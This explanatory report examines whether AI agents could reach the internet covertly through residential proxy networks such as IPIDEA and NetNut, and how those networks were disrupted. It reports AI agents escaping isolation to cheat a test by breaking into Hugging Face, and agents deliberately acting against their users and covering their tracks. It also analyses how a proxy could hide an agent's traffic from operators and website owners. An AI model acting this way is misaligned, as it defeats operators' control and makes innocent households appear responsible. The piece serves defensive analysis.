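# Could misaligned AI agents get covert internet access through residential proxy markets?

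## What residential proxies, egress filters and IP reputation are

A residential proxy relays a customer's internet traffic through somebody's home connection, so the destination website receives the home's IP address instead of the customer's. Businesses use residential proxies to monitor prices, check advertisements and collect data from websites, according to Corrons and Rubín's *Your IP, Their Traffic* (2026). Criminals use them to hide their location. The people whose connections carry the traffic often know little about it. Corrons and Rubín report a survey of US consumers in which 17.2% said they currently use an app that rewards them for sharing spare bandwidth, but only 8.8% could correctly identify how a residential proxy works.

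An AI agent, roughly as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it, is an AI that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, for example by writing files or acting on the web, with little or no human oversight. It is misaligned when its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, applies this definition to everything from ordinary errors to strategic deception. The narrower case relevant to proxies is an agent that seeks internet access nobody gave it.

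In July 2026, during internal security tests at OpenAI, agents got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a main driver was that the agents were trying to cheat on their test by looking up solutions, so the break-in didn't require a broader hostile plan. Two months earlier, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had published a report on agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Decoder, a technology news site, recounted in August 2026 that the report documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, some of which involved escapes from isolation or attempts to cover their tracks. These incidents give anyone who runs agents reason to consider what such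 an agent could do if it could buy or borrow a proxy account.

### Why a home address is worth paying for

Data crosses the internet in packets, and each packet carries two numbers, the IP addresses of its source and destination. Replies go to the source address. Organisations hold IP addresses in blocks and assign them to their own machines or customers. A cloud company's blocks serve computers in data centres, while a consumer internet provider's blocks serve homes and phones. Records of who holds each block are public, so a website can usually identify a visitor's type of connection instantly.

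An IP address reveals little about who the visitor is. A family's devices all share one address, and some providers put far more people behind a single one. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026) attempts to identify these heavily shared addresses from their traffic patterns. Heavy traffic alone isn't enough, because a single busy program can also produce it, but traffic from many people rises and falls smoothly over the day, which a program's traffic may not do.

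Websites trust home addresses more than data-centre ones on the rough assumption that people browse from homes and programs run in data centres. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers website owners a ready-made rule that blocks visitors from hosting and cloud companies, which AWS's *IP reputation rule groups* describes as "less likely to source end-user traffic". Companies that sell bot protection also throttle or block known cloud addresses, which is why data collectors turn to home connections, as buchodi explains in *The Smart TV in Your LivingRoom Is a Node* (2026).

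Blocking a home address can also easily turn away a paying customer, which blocking a data-centre address rarely does. In a forum post, *our ip addresses got blocked by AWS WAF*, an employee of an internet provider complained that AWS had classed all of the company's addresses as a hosting provider's, although only about 8 to 10% of the ones in use served hosting. As a result, customers at home found that certain websites and apps no longer worked. This is only one person's complaint.

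IP reputation is a judgement of how trustworthy an address is, based on its type and past behaviour. AWS maintains lists covering both, with one for addresses it has identified as actively malicious and others for hosting companies and services that mask their users. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, builds its lists by combining open data with what it observes each address doing across its own network. A home IP address passes the test of type by definition, but its past behaviour is hard to establish. *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, explains that providers regularly give households new addresses, so a bad record may soon be attached to another household's address. One address can also carry both a proxy user's traffic and the household's own within a short time.

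Residential proxy sellers know that their product is the residential address. To record proxy traffic for *Shining Light into the Tunnel*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) first volunteered rented cloud computers to three services. All three rejected the machines, with an error message that their addresses did not qualify, although a relay in a data centre would have moved the packets just as well.

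### One request, from customer to website

When a program requests a page from an online shop without a proxy, it connects directly and the shop sees its IP address. If the program uses a residential proxy, the request makes three hops.

1. The program connects to the gateway, a server that belongs to the proxy seller, and tells it which website it wants.
2. The gateway chooses an exit node, which is a device in somebody's home, and passes the request to it. The customer can often choose where this home should be, down to the state and city, according to the FBI's *Evading Residential Proxy Networks*, a public notice of March 2026. The device's owner may have agreed to the arrangement or may know nothing about it.
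3. The exit node opens a new connection to the shop, from the home's address, and sends the request on.

The shop's response returns by the same route. The customer and the exit node never contact each other directly, because all traffic between them goes through the gateway.

How much the parties along the way can read depends on encryption. When a web address begins with "https", the visitor's software and the website agree on keys and encrypt what they exchange. A residential proxy normally leaves that encryption intact. For *Residential Proxy Detection*, a 2026 Stanford student project, Barnes and Vezich Tamayo enrolled their own connection as an exit node with two services and recorded what passed through it for 69 hours. Of 38,803 connections, about 92% were encrypted all the way from the unknown customer to the website, and under 2% carried readable data. They could still list many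 of the sites that customers visited, because a site's name is commonly sent unencrypted when a connection is set up or when a device looks up the site's address. The sample is small, covering one exit node over three days, and nearly all of the readable data came from one of the two services.

Four parties are in a position to watch such a request, and each has a different piece of it.

| Observer | What it can tell about the customer | What it can tell about the route | What it can read of an encrypted exchange |
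|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's own network | Which of its machines is sending | A connection to the gateway; the website's name only in some cases | Amount and timing |
| The proxy seller | The address that connects, and the account that pays | Gateway, exit node and website | Amount and timing |
| The exit node's home network and internet provider | Nothing directly | Gateway on one side, website on the other | Amount and timing |
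| The website | Only what the customer reveals in the exchange | The exit node's home address | Everything |

An administrator of the customer's own network sees one of its machines connecting to the gateway instead of the shop, whichever connection method the customer uses. The method determines whether the shop's name is also visible. Huang and colleagues found services that accept anything from ordinary web proxying to several kinds of virtual private network (VPN), which adds its own layer of encryption to all traffic. With a VPN, the administrator would see little besides the connection to the gateway.

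The proxy seller is the only one of the four that can routinely see both who connected and where the request went. Its records are therefore the most useful evidence after an incident, if it keeps them and an investigator can obtain them. Where a reseller stands between the customer and the company that runs the exit nodes, the two firms may hold different parts of the record.

Huang and colleagues sorted the traffic at the exit node into three groups. "Tunnel" flows run between the home device and the gateway, "relayed" flows run between the home device and the websites that customers want, and "control" flows maintain the device's connection to the service. The home's internet provider carries all three, so in principle it can observe the relaying well, though it cannot see the customer. However, *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home* (Whittaker, 2026) describes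 providers and phone companies as alarmed by a threat that they know is there but cannot see well, because proxy traffic blends in with the household's other traffic.

The website receives the contents of a request but not the address of the client that originally sent it. AWS warns users of its reputation rules that when a request has come through one or more proxies, the rules check the last proxy's address, not the original client's. With a residential proxy, the last address is that of the home connection. A customer who logs in to a known account still identifies themselves. The relay can also leave traces in the timing of a connection, which are often large enough to identify residential proxy traffic, according to *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026).

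### Filters where traffic starts and where it arrives

AI agents usually run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what their code can reach or change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) gives limits on internet access and file permissions as typical examples. OpenAI carries out its models' actions on isolated virtual computers in the cloud and switches off internet access for some tasks.

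When an agent needs some internet access, that access can be limited with egress filtering, which uses rules to decide which outbound connections may leave a network or sandbox. *Outbound Traffic Filtering*, an entry in a public catalogue of defensive techniques from the US research nonprofit MITRE, places these filters either on the machine itself or on the network link its traffic has to cross. The rules can look at a connection's destination, type or contents. Rules about destinations can use either an allowlist, which blocks everything except the listed destinations, or a denylist, which blocks only the listed ones.

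MITRE's *Filter Network Traffic* covers outbound and inbound filters together, but a residential proxy affects them differently. An egress filter works where the traffic starts and mainly checks where a connection is going. A website's reputation filter works where the traffic arrives and checks where the connection came from. The proxy's home address appears only on the last hop, so the egress filter checks the connection to the proxy service's gateway instead.

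Suppose a sandbox's allowlist permits connections only to a server that supplies software packages. If an agent inside has a valid proxy account and tries to connect to the proxy gateway, the filter drops the connection because the gateway isn't on the list. The traffic never reaches a home device, so the reputation of the exit node's IP address doesn't matter. If the sandbox instead has open internet access, or a denylist that doesn't include the gateway, the connection goes through. The sandbox operator's log then records traffic to an unfamiliar server, while the website's log records a visitor from a house in Ohio, for example.

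Some organisations apply reputation lists to traffic on their own networks. The FBI advises businesses to block addresses known to be associated with residential proxy networks. A list of exit nodes helps a website block visitors who arrive through proxies, but it would not stop a machine inside a business from becoming a proxy customer, because that machine connects only to the proxy provider's gateway. To block that outbound traffic, the list would have to include the gateways' addresses.

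### Hidden from whom?

Covert egress is outbound traffic that conceals its existence, origin or destination from the people meant to oversee it. For AI agents, this definition combines two cases that are better kept separate. The traffic can be hidden from the agent's operator, who then does not know that the agent has reached the internet or what it is doing there. Or the traffic's origin can be hidden from the owner of the destination site, who sees a visitor but cannot tell that it is an AI agent in a company's data centre.

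A residential proxy directly hides the source of traffic only from the destination. It does not get an agent out of a closed sandbox or remove the connection to the proxy gateway from the operator's logs. It can keep the operator from seeing which website the agent reaches through the gateway, but so can any relay, including one in a data centre. The agent would need another way to hide from its operator, such as using a path the operator does not monitor or relying on the operator not to check the logs.

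Hiding its origin from the destination may still help an agent indirectly. Some operators will learn of an agent's misconduct only when an outsider complains, and the outsider has to know whom to contact. If an agent attacked a website from its sandbox's own IP address, the site's owner could look up the cloud company and report the attack. If the agent used a residential proxy, the site's owner would trace the attack to a household instead, and the FBI warns that the household's owner would then appear responsible.

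## How the IPIDEA network of home devices was built

Residential proxy sellers have long said that the households behind their addresses agreed to take part. *Resident Evil*, a 2019 paper by Mi, Feng and colleagues, was the first large academic test of that claim.

The team bought access to five services and, over about four months of 2017, sent 62 million requests through them to its own web servers. Each request asked for a different, made-up web address, so the researchers could tell which service had carried it and record the exit node's IP address. They collected 6.18 million distinct addresses. A classifier they built from public internet records labeled about 95% of these as residential, so the sellers' claim to offer residential addresses was mostly true.

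It was harder to establish whether the owners of the devices had consented. Only the largest of the five services openly recruited volunteers, through a free VPN program whose users relayed each other's traffic. Mi and colleagues probed each address as soon as they saw it, before it could pass to another household, to find out what the exit nodes were. They identified the equipment at 547,497 addresses, about 9% of the total, and found connected devices such as routers, cameras, video recorders and printers at 237,029 of these. Most of the devices were routers or similar equipment, which may have just stood in front of the real exit node, so the count is weaker evidence that owners hadn't consented than it looks. Webcams and video recorders made up about 7%. Still, few people would volunteer a security camera as a proxy, and the largest service had cameras and printers in its network although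 it offered no volunteer software for them.

Better evidence came from a security company's logs of suspicious programs on its customers' computers. Mi and colleagues searched the logs for made-up web addresses they had requested through the proxies, and found 67 programs that had relayed those requests. All five services used such programs, and antivirus tools flagged 50 of the 67 as malicious. The researchers concluded that all five services used some devices without their owners' consent, though their data can't show what share of the exit nodes these made up.

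The researchers also found a small service that appeared to be reselling access from the largest one. About two thirds of the addresses they saw at the small service turned up at the largest within the same hour. When the researchers signed up, the largest service asked for photo ID and explained its traffic policy in a video call, while the small one made no background check. A customer whom the largest service would have refused could therefore have reached many of the same homes through the small one. These findings describe the market in 2017, but IPIDEA was later built from the same components.

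### How a phone or TV box becomes an exit node

IPIDEA is a Chinese company. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *No Place Like Home Network* (2026) described the company's residential proxy network as the world's largest.

IPIDEA added home devices to its network by paying app developers. SC Media, a security trade publication, reports that IPIDEA marketed four proxy SDKs (Castar, Earn, Hex and Packet) to developers as a way to make money from their apps. Developers added one of these components to an app, and IPIDEA paid them for each download, according to iTnews' *Google busts giant IPIDEA residential proxy network*. The apps included games, utilities and VPNs. People who installed them got the app they wanted along with software that turned their device into an exit node.

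Some users knew their devices were enrolled, but most did not. Google found that many of the malicious apps it analysed never disclosed the enrolment, and that sellers' claims of ethical sourcing were "often incorrect or overstated", as quoted by SecurityWeek. IPIDEA disputes this and told reporters that it operates transparently and responsibly, according to iTnews' *Global proxy operator IPIDEA denies Google's malicious intent allegations*. The two accounts could both be partly true, since a company can ask developers to inform their users and still profit when they don't.

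The same trade extends well beyond IPIDEA. Nokia's *One year later* (2026), by the head of technology for the company's network security products, counts a dozen or so vendors that pay developers to embed proxy software, and reports that most of the apps don't appear to notify their users. *Residential Proxies Are a National Security Threat* (Gold, 2026) reports that LG moved to ban proxy apps from its TVs after researchers found that over 42% of its TV apps could covertly turn a set into a proxy. An app that contains the software isn't necessarily relaying traffic at any given moment.

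Proxy sellers have plenty of money to pay developers. Nokia cites analysts' estimates that the residential proxy market grew from under $100 million to between $2 billion and $3 billion in five years, mostly because AI companies want home IP addresses to collect training data from websites that restrict automated visitors.

VPN apps are an especially convenient way to get proxy code onto home devices. People install them to reroute their traffic, so a connection to an unfamiliar server attracts little suspicion. SecurityWeek reported that IPIDEA controlled VPN products of its own as well as the SDKs. Users of a free VPN may not realise that other people are sending traffic through their IP address.

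Other apps openly offer a small payment, a reward or a premium feature to people who share "unused" bandwidth. Corrons and Rubín say the offer sounds harmless because a home connection sits idle most of the time. Google's threat researchers list these apps among the main ways malicious proxy networks grow. Few people know how a residential proxy works, so many who agree to share their bandwidth probably don't understand that a stranger's login attempts or scraping may appear to come from their home.

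People who buy a cheap TV box may join a proxy network without choosing to. Nokia describes Android streaming boxes and digital picture frames that leave the factory with a backdoor, which connects them to a proxy network as soon as the buyer plugs them in. Nokia is describing residential proxies in general, not IPIDEA's own supply, but some of the devices are easy to buy. In November 2025 Krebs on Security, a security news site, asked whether Android streaming boxes were part of a botnet, a group of hijacked devices under common control. It used the example of a box sold for around $400 by retailers including Best Buy and Walmart, so a higher price or a familiar shop doesn't guarantee that a box is safe. Whittaker also lists browser extensions and pirated video games as carriers.

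Bitsight's *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems* describes a range from people who knowingly sell their bandwidth to people whose devices were hijacked. In between are people who accepted the terms of a free app without noticing the proxy software bundled with it. Even willing sellers can rarely consent on behalf of everyone affected. Lumen, a US telecoms company whose Black Lotus Labs tracks botnets from its own internet backbone, points out that internet providers often forbid customers to resell their bandwidth. And if someone with proxy software on their phone joins a coffee shop's Wi-Fi, the shop's connection becomes part of the proxy network without the shop's consent.

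### Two tiers of servers, many brands

An enrolled device needs instructions. In Google's account, which SC Media and SecurityWeek both summarise, it gets them in two stages:

1. The device contacts a "tier one" server, reports some diagnostic information about itself and receives the addresses of "tier two" servers.
2. It then checks in with the tier two servers repeatedly, asking for work. When a customer's request is waiting, the device collects it and passes it on to its destination.

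Each SDK had its own tier one domains, which made the four look like separate products, but they all used the same pool of about 7,400 tier two servers. The number of servers changed daily with demand. The shared pool and similar code connected the SDKs to a single operator.

In both stages, the home device starts the connection to the server. Home routers generally block uninvited connections from outside but allow outgoing ones, so this works without changing the router's settings. Because the devices must contact the control servers, an internet provider can cut them off from their instructions by blocking those servers. Nokia reports that infected devices then become inactive, although they stay infected. The block does little against a proxy customer, such as an AI agent in a data centre, because the customer connects only to the gateway.

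Mi and colleagues had seen a version of this separation in 2017. They found a hidden layer of servers between the gateways that customers used and the exit nodes. Security tools had labelled some of these hidden servers malicious, but all the gateways had clean records. Someone who checked only the reputation of a gateway's address could therefore have missed that the service also relied on servers already labelled malicious.

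Decipher's *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network* (2026) reports that IPIDEA also shared common control with a number of seemingly independent proxy and VPN brands, and IST gives their number as 13. Through reseller agreements, brands that IPIDEA didn't control offered its exit nodes too. *Inside the Residential Proxy Underground*, by IPinfo, a company that sells data about IP addresses, covers more than 110 provider networks and likewise reports that supposedly independent brands offered identical addresses. If a denylist is used to keep a sandbox from reaching residential proxies, blocking one brand's gateway doesn't block another's, even when both lead to the same home devices.

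### How large was it?

Published sizes for residential proxy networks differ so widely that they can seem to describe different networks. Often they are counts of different things.

Lumen counted close to ten million distinct IP addresses a day for IPIDEA in July 2026. Daily addresses are the easiest quantity to observe, but they can overstate or understate the number of devices. A phone that relays traffic from home, a mobile network and an office's Wi-Fi in one morning adds three addresses, while two infected TV boxes in the same house share one. Mi and colleagues found that 90% of addresses relayed traffic for less than 15 minutes, so they treated their 6.18 million addresses as an upper limit on the number of devices. Their total also covers several months, so comparing it with Lumen's daily count can't show that the market grew.

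Efforts to clean up or cut off a network have to reduce its number of devices, which is hard to estimate. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) calls estimating the size of such networks "extremely challenging". Google said only that its action had removed "millions" of devices from IPIDEA's pool.

The largest service in the 2017 measurement advertised 30 million addresses, but Mi and colleagues found about four million of them with 16 million requests. They couldn't explain the gap. The seller may have exaggerated, or it may have counted every address it had ever used. Resale also inflates advertised totals. Lumen describes how a provider with 500,000 infected devices can offer customers five million by adding devices from other networks. The widest gap in Lumen's report is for a smaller service that Dutch police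 disrupted. The police put it at 17 million addresses, while Lumen had tracked an average of 100,000 to 200,000 victims.

The daily number of addresses is the most useful of the three figures to a website that wants to block proxy visitors, because each address is a potential blocklist entry and most will be out of date by the next day. The network's size hardly matters to the operator of an AI agent, since an agent that needs to look like a household needs only one working exit node at a time.

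### The disruption of January 2026

In one week of January 2026, Google saw more than 550 of the threat groups it tracks using addresses it had identified as IPIDEA exit nodes, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*. They included groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Some broke into organisations' cloud software and internal systems, and some tried common passwords against many accounts.

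The figure shows that the groups' traffic came out of those addresses, but not that all 550 groups had accounts with IPIDEA, because some could have come through a reseller. Lumen also often finds several networks' proxy software on one device, so a single address may serve customers of unrelated sellers. Either way, a large and varied set of attackers found this kind of cover worth using.

On 28 January Google announced that it had taken legal action to seize the domains that controlled the devices, as Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026) reported. It also targeted the domains that marketed the service and its SDKs. Android's built-in security software, Play Protect, began to warn users about apps that contained IPIDEA's code and to remove or block them. Google's *Here’s how we disrupted a massive, malicious proxy network* (2026) adds that the company shared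 its research with others to keep IPIDEA from returning.

The measures had gaps from the start. IPIDEA's SDKs ran on Windows as well as Android, and Play Protect does not protect Windows computers. It also does not protect Android TV boxes that Google has not certified, which include many of the cheapest models. The measures affected these devices mainly by taking away the control domains, and an operator can register new ones.

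Several companies measured what happened next, including GreyNoise, a security company whose sensors record hostile traffic across the internet. Help Net Security reported GreyNoise's results in *Residential proxies make a mockery of IP-based defenses*.

| What changed at IPIDEA | By how much | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Network capacity | Down about 40% | GreyNoise, in Help Net Security |
| Hostile sessions from home addresses that matched IPIDEA's traffic patterns | Down 46% from December to February | GreyNoise, in Help Net Security |
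| Total traffic | Down about 33% | Lumen |
| Infected devices | Down 25%, for months | Lumen |

Google's action very likely had a real effect, because the estimates are close and GreyNoise and Lumen observe the network from different places. GreyNoise's sensors receive mostly scanning and attacks, while Lumen sees traffic crossing its backbone. The 46% figure is the least certain measure of that effect, since attackers may have changed their habits between December and February for other reasons. Lumen and Nokia both sell protection against these networks, which gives them a commercial reason to present the threat as persistent, but their figures still indicate that Google reduced the network considerably.

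As sessions from homes fell, GreyNoise saw sessions from hosting companies rise. It interprets this as operators replacing the lost capacity with data-centre machines. If so, some customers temporarily got a worse product, because many websites distrust data-centre addresses.

Nokia found that residential proxy traffic from the United States dropped sharply and stayed down, while Brazil and the rest of Latin America made up the difference. The shift hurt sellers in a way that a count of addresses wouldn't show, because a fraudster who needs to look like a shopper in Texas has little use for a Brazilian address. By Nokia's figures, customers had been paying up to $95 to lease one US home address for two weeks, compared with 30 cents for one in Eastern Europe.

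### Buying back what was lost

IPIDEA was running again within hours, though at a much reduced size. Aviatrix, a cloud security company, cites reporting that it had rebounded to half its former size within those hours. Lumen's numbers are consistent with this. They imply about four million daily addresses immediately after the disruption and a lasting loss of only a quarter of the devices, so IPIDEA must have quickly recovered much of what it first lost. The rest took longer. In late March IPIDEA was testing and deploying new control servers, by mid-May it had moved most of its devices to them, and in early July it passed its old size. Nokia says the disrupted networks generally recovered in weeks rather than months, but it is describing control servers and overall volume, which can return before one operator has rebuilt its own stock of devices.

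IPIDEA could keep serving customers in the meantime because it could buy exit nodes from competitors. Google's researchers directly observed that operators who lost part of their own botnet began buying capacity from rivals, in effect becoming resellers.

This works because the customer deals only with the seller's gateway and usually cannot find out who enrolled the home at the other end. If the seller loses its own devices, it can point its gateway at another company's gateway and keep operating under the same name with the same accounts. Each request then makes one more hop, which the website cannot detect.

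IPIDEA also had business links with other proxy services before Google's action. Most major proxy services have programmes for resellers, according to Lumen, and at least four large services had connections to IPIDEA's systems in 2025 and 2026. One of them was NetNut, another large network with its own resellers. Google's action left these connections intact, and Lumen believes they helped IPIDEA recover quickly.

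Competitors sell a damaged rival access to infected devices rather than let it go under. According to Lumen, they do this because infected devices are easy to acquire, so the sale brings in money at little cost, and because the seller may need the same favour after the next police operation. The networks' dependence on one another was visible when IPIDEA went down. NetNut's own botnet shrank by about 15%, and another Chinese-run network lost devices from February to May, probably because IPIDEA's troubles had disrupted the spread of its malware. A third large network lost no devices.

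A proxy seller that buys capacity from other networks has to share the revenue, which is why operators rebuild their own botnets when they can. It also has less control over quality. A smaller service that Lumen disrupted in 2024 struggled for months, then began reselling other networks' addresses and warned its customers that the new ones might be of "worse quality".

The Dutch case shows resale most clearly, because the botnet never came back. As soon as police had taken it down, Lumen saw heavy traffic from the service's remaining servers to the gateways of two other proxy companies. Customers experienced almost no interruption. Although police had removed every device the service controlled, it stayed in business because it still had its sales operation and its suppliers.

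Google concluded that it would have to target several connected providers instead of one at a time. On 2 July 2026, around the time IPIDEA regained its former size, Google acted with the FBI, Lumen and others against NetNut.

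## How NetNut sold access, and who can buy it

Alarum Technologies, an Israeli company whose shares trade on Nasdaq, bought NetNut in 2019. *Monetizing the Last Mile* (Sean S., 2026), a study for the proxy-tracking company Spur, traces NetNut's origins to DiviNetworks, a Tel Aviv firm that built relationships with internet providers and paid them for the use of their IP addresses. NetNut sold customers access to these addresses, and later added mobile and data-centre addresses and exit nodes in people's homes.

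NetNut's original product let customers send traffic out through an organisation's addresses, so it didn't need devices in people's homes. Someone who controlled the organisation's router set it up to allow this, and DiviNetworks paid for the access. Of about 80,000 test requests that Spur observed through the product, roughly 21% left from addresses of Howard University in Washington, and they came from every part of the address block that the university was using. DiviNetworks' public calculator estimates the income from a US block of that size at $13,208 a month. Students and staff had no way to refuse, since nothing ran on their own computers. Spur lists several kinds of people who could make such an arrangement, from an outside contractor to a single engineer acting alone. The university didn't answer Spur's messages.

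### Direct sales and resellers

Customers could buy from NetNut itself or from a reseller. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a programme that let other companies sell access to NetNut's network under their own brands, and has "high confidence" that many popular brands did so. Chris Formosa, a researcher at Lumen, told Krebs on Security (2026) that many services resold NetNut's exit nodes instead of building their own networks, so the same addresses appeared across the industry.

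By Lumen's count, NetNut controlled more than 1,000 servers, about 400 of which were gateways. The gateways sent requests either to about 250 servers that controlled a botnet called Popa, or to a layer of 400 servers that helped run a different botnet, which had close to 400,000 IP addresses a day. NetNut probably sold other companies' exit nodes too. Nearly three quarters of the devices in another large botnet, run by Chinese operators, appeared in Spur's data as NetNut's. Lumen infers that NetNut was reselling them, either directly or through a third company.

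Overlap of this kind is normal in the industry. The Digital Citizens Alliance, a US nonprofit, tracked 26 million home IP addresses across seven proxy providers for 30 days and found nearly half of them at more than one provider (Muncaster, 2026, *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services*). Resale probably explains much of this, but a shared address doesn't prove resale, since one household may run apps from two providers.

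### What a gigabyte costs

Residential proxy sellers usually charge by the gigabyte and give discounts for volume. When NetNut opened in 2017, it charged $3.50 to $15 per gigabyte, depending on how much a customer used, according to *Popa*, a report by the proxy-tracking company Synthient. Lumen observes that large sellers that rely on malware compete mainly on volume and price, and do little or nothing to monitor what customers send.

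The people who share their connections receive a small part of the price. For *How Peer2Profit and Astroproxy Turn Your Bandwidth Into Someone Else's Product*, the security company Silent Push enrolled a phone with a clean home IP address in an app that pays people for bandwidth. About ten minutes later, it found the address on sale at a commercial proxy service. This let the company compare what the app paid with what the proxy service charged.

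| Type of connection | Paid to the sharer, per GB | Charged to the buyer, per GB | Buyer's price as a multiple of the sharer's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | $0.28 | $7.60 | 27 |
| Mobile | $0.35 | $13.44 | 38 |
| Data centre | $0.10 | $3.95 | 40 |

The app's old website promised sharers an average of $6.37 a month. At the home rate, a sharer would earn that from about 23 gigabytes, which would cost a buyer about $173. The difference is not all profit, because the two services have to run servers and find customers, and large buyers may pay less than the listed price. These prices come from one pair of companies, and NetNut's margins may have been different.

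An operator who infects devices pays the household nothing. In iTnews' *AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem*, Synthient founder Benjamin Brundage largely attributes the fall in proxy prices to networks that rely on botnets. Sellers who pay willing households therefore compete with sellers who get their supply almost for free.

Brundage also thinks AI is driving demand, and AI companies now collect web pages to answer questions with current information as well as to train models. The Next Web's *Ethical proxy sourcing challenges* reports that one of the largest proxy companies reached $300 million in annualised revenue and was growing by 50% a year. This collection also strains websites. In a survey by the Confederation of Open Access Repositories, whose members run free archives of research, more than 90% of respondents reported aggressive bots, usually more than once a week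 and often with slowdowns or outages. The survey covered all kinds of bots and didn't measure how many came through home connections.

IST argues that the volume of all this scraping makes criminals' traffic harder to pick out. An AI agent's traffic would be harder to pick out too, because its few thousand requests would be a tiny part of what a large seller carries in an hour.

### The evidence linking NetNut to Popa

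Popa is a proxy SDK for Android phones and TV boxes, and also the name of the botnet of devices that run it. In May 2026, scraping disrupted several organisations whose websites are hosted by Qurium, a foundation. Qurium came across Popa while investigating. The requests were spread evenly across more than 1.4 million IP addresses, so blocking individual addresses would have done little. Qurium recognised some of the domains involved from a 2025 report on Popa by the Chinese security company XLAB.

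Synthient ran the clearest test of Popa's link to NetNut. On 17 June 2026, its researchers ran the Popa SDK on their own device, then sent a marked request to NetNut's gateway, as a customer would. The request left through their device and reached a server they also controlled. At least some Popa devices were therefore exit nodes for NetNut's customers.

Krebs on Security quotes Synthient as saying this proves "without a shadow of a doubt" that NetNut was using Popa. Synthient is more cautious in its published report. It doesn't claim to establish how the SDK reached people's devices or whether NetNut knew about it, and it says resellers, or someone using the SDK without permission, could explain some of the evidence. This caution is reasonable because a gateway can pass requests to another company's network.

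Other evidence bears on who ran Popa. Synthient found 18 apps, dating from 2020 to 2026, whose proxy software contacted a NetNut web address directly. Qurium found that one of Popa's control domains belonged to a software company whose founder is NetNut's vice president of research and development. The founder told Krebs on Security that the company had sold the SDK and ceased operations about five years earlier, that the buyers could have changed the SDK since, and that neither he nor NetNut ran the network. Lumen later reported that a NetNut server had opened remote-administration connections to servers behind another domain, which the authorities then seized. It is harder to attribute these connections to a reseller, since customers and resellers don't normally administer a supplier's servers.

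Qurium cautions that no single technical observation establishes the connection, and relies on the observations taken together. Google went further in July and stated as its own finding that NetNut filled its botnet by distributing SDKs for smart TVs and streaming boxes. The evidence that NetNut's customers used Popa devices is very strong. The public evidence that NetNut ran Popa is also good, but more of it is circumstantial.

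Alarum told Krebs on Security that the reports by Synthient and Qurium contained "demonstrably inaccurate assertions and flawed deductions", and that the SDKs share bandwidth without compromising a device or making it part of a botnet. It also said that NetNut emphasised notice and consent, checked its customers and monitored for misuse. But Synthient found that although the newest version of the SDK can display a consent request if the app's publisher switches it on, none of the more than 20 publishers it examined did so. These publishers may not be representative of all publishers.

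Google estimates that NetNut's network contained at least two million devices. In one week of June 2026, Google saw 316 "threat clusters" using suspected NetNut exit nodes. A threat cluster is a set of hostile activity that analysts attribute to one actor, often before they know who it is. The clusters included activity by both criminals and spies. Google says such groups can use NetNut to hide their location when they enter a victim's systems, connect to their own servers or try common passwords on many accounts. As with IPIDEA, Google counted the groups it saw using the exit nodes, so some may have bought access under another brand.

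### The seizure of July 2026

On 2 July the FBI and its partners seized hundreds of domains associated with NetNut (Krebs on Security, *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet*, 2026). Google disabled the Google accounts that NetNut had used to control devices, and used Android's built-in protection to disable apps that contained the SDKs. There was some confusion at first because the FBI's banner appeared on one NetNut website while the main commercial one stayed online for a time (Poireault, *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*, 2026). Both websites were less important to the network than the domains used to send instructions to devices.

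FBI agents had been looking into NetNut's links with Popa for more than a year, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in CTech's *FBI investigation into Alarum sparks stock rout and service suspension*. Alarum's shares fell 71% in Tel Aviv the day after the seizure. The company said it would cooperate with the authorities, and over the weekend it suspended traffic on the affected services for several days. On 3 July, Alarum said it was still investigating whether third parties had used its network unlawfully, according to the law firm Robbins Geller's page about a shareholder suit against the company.

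Layer3 Intel, which maintains a database of proxy addresses, tracked the shutdown from outside in *Measuring the NetNut takedown*. Before the seizure, it saw about 1.2 million NetNut addresses an hour. That number began to drop within hours of the seizure and was down 99.9% on 5 July. Alarum's own suspension may account for the last part of the fall, so the seizure alone might not have taken the network entirely offline.

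Most of the home connections stayed on the market. Layer3 Intel found 78.8% of the addresses it had seen on NetNut in the last two days before the shutdown on other proxy networks over the next fortnight. Home addresses come and go anyway, so the company ran the same check for a date in early June, when there was no takedown, and found 86.3%. The difference between the two figures measures the takedown's effect better than either figure alone. Based on this comparison, the takedown appears to have removed about 1.06 million of the 33 million addresses seen in NetNut's final month from the wider market, or around 3%.

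This measurement comes from one company, uses one earlier month as a baseline, and counts addresses instead of devices. Layer3 Intel also argues that Google picks targets to protect its search results from scrapers. Its evidence for that is mostly timing, but the measurement doesn't depend on this argument.

The software also stayed on many computers after the seizure. In September 2026, Corrons and Rubín still counted around 474,000 active users with NetNut software on Windows computers that their company protects. Even where the software relays no traffic, whoever regains control of the network could use it.

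### Lawful customers and willing households

Many customers have ordinary reasons to want a home IP address. A company that monitors prices or checks its advertisements in another country could get a different page, or no page at all, if it connected from a data centre. Corrons and Rubín report that the customers of one large seller include NBCUniversal, Deloitte and McDonald's. Some people use residential proxies for privacy or to watch programmes that aren't available where they live.

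Sellers who openly recruit households argue that this demand will exist anyway, and that they can meet it without deceiving anyone. They say that households agree and get something in return, and that they vet their customers. Some do take vetting seriously. Spur, a critic of the industry, told Krebs on Security (2025) that two of the largest sellers require a video call with every customer and strictly forbid resale. Banning all residential proxies would put such companies out of business along with the botnets.

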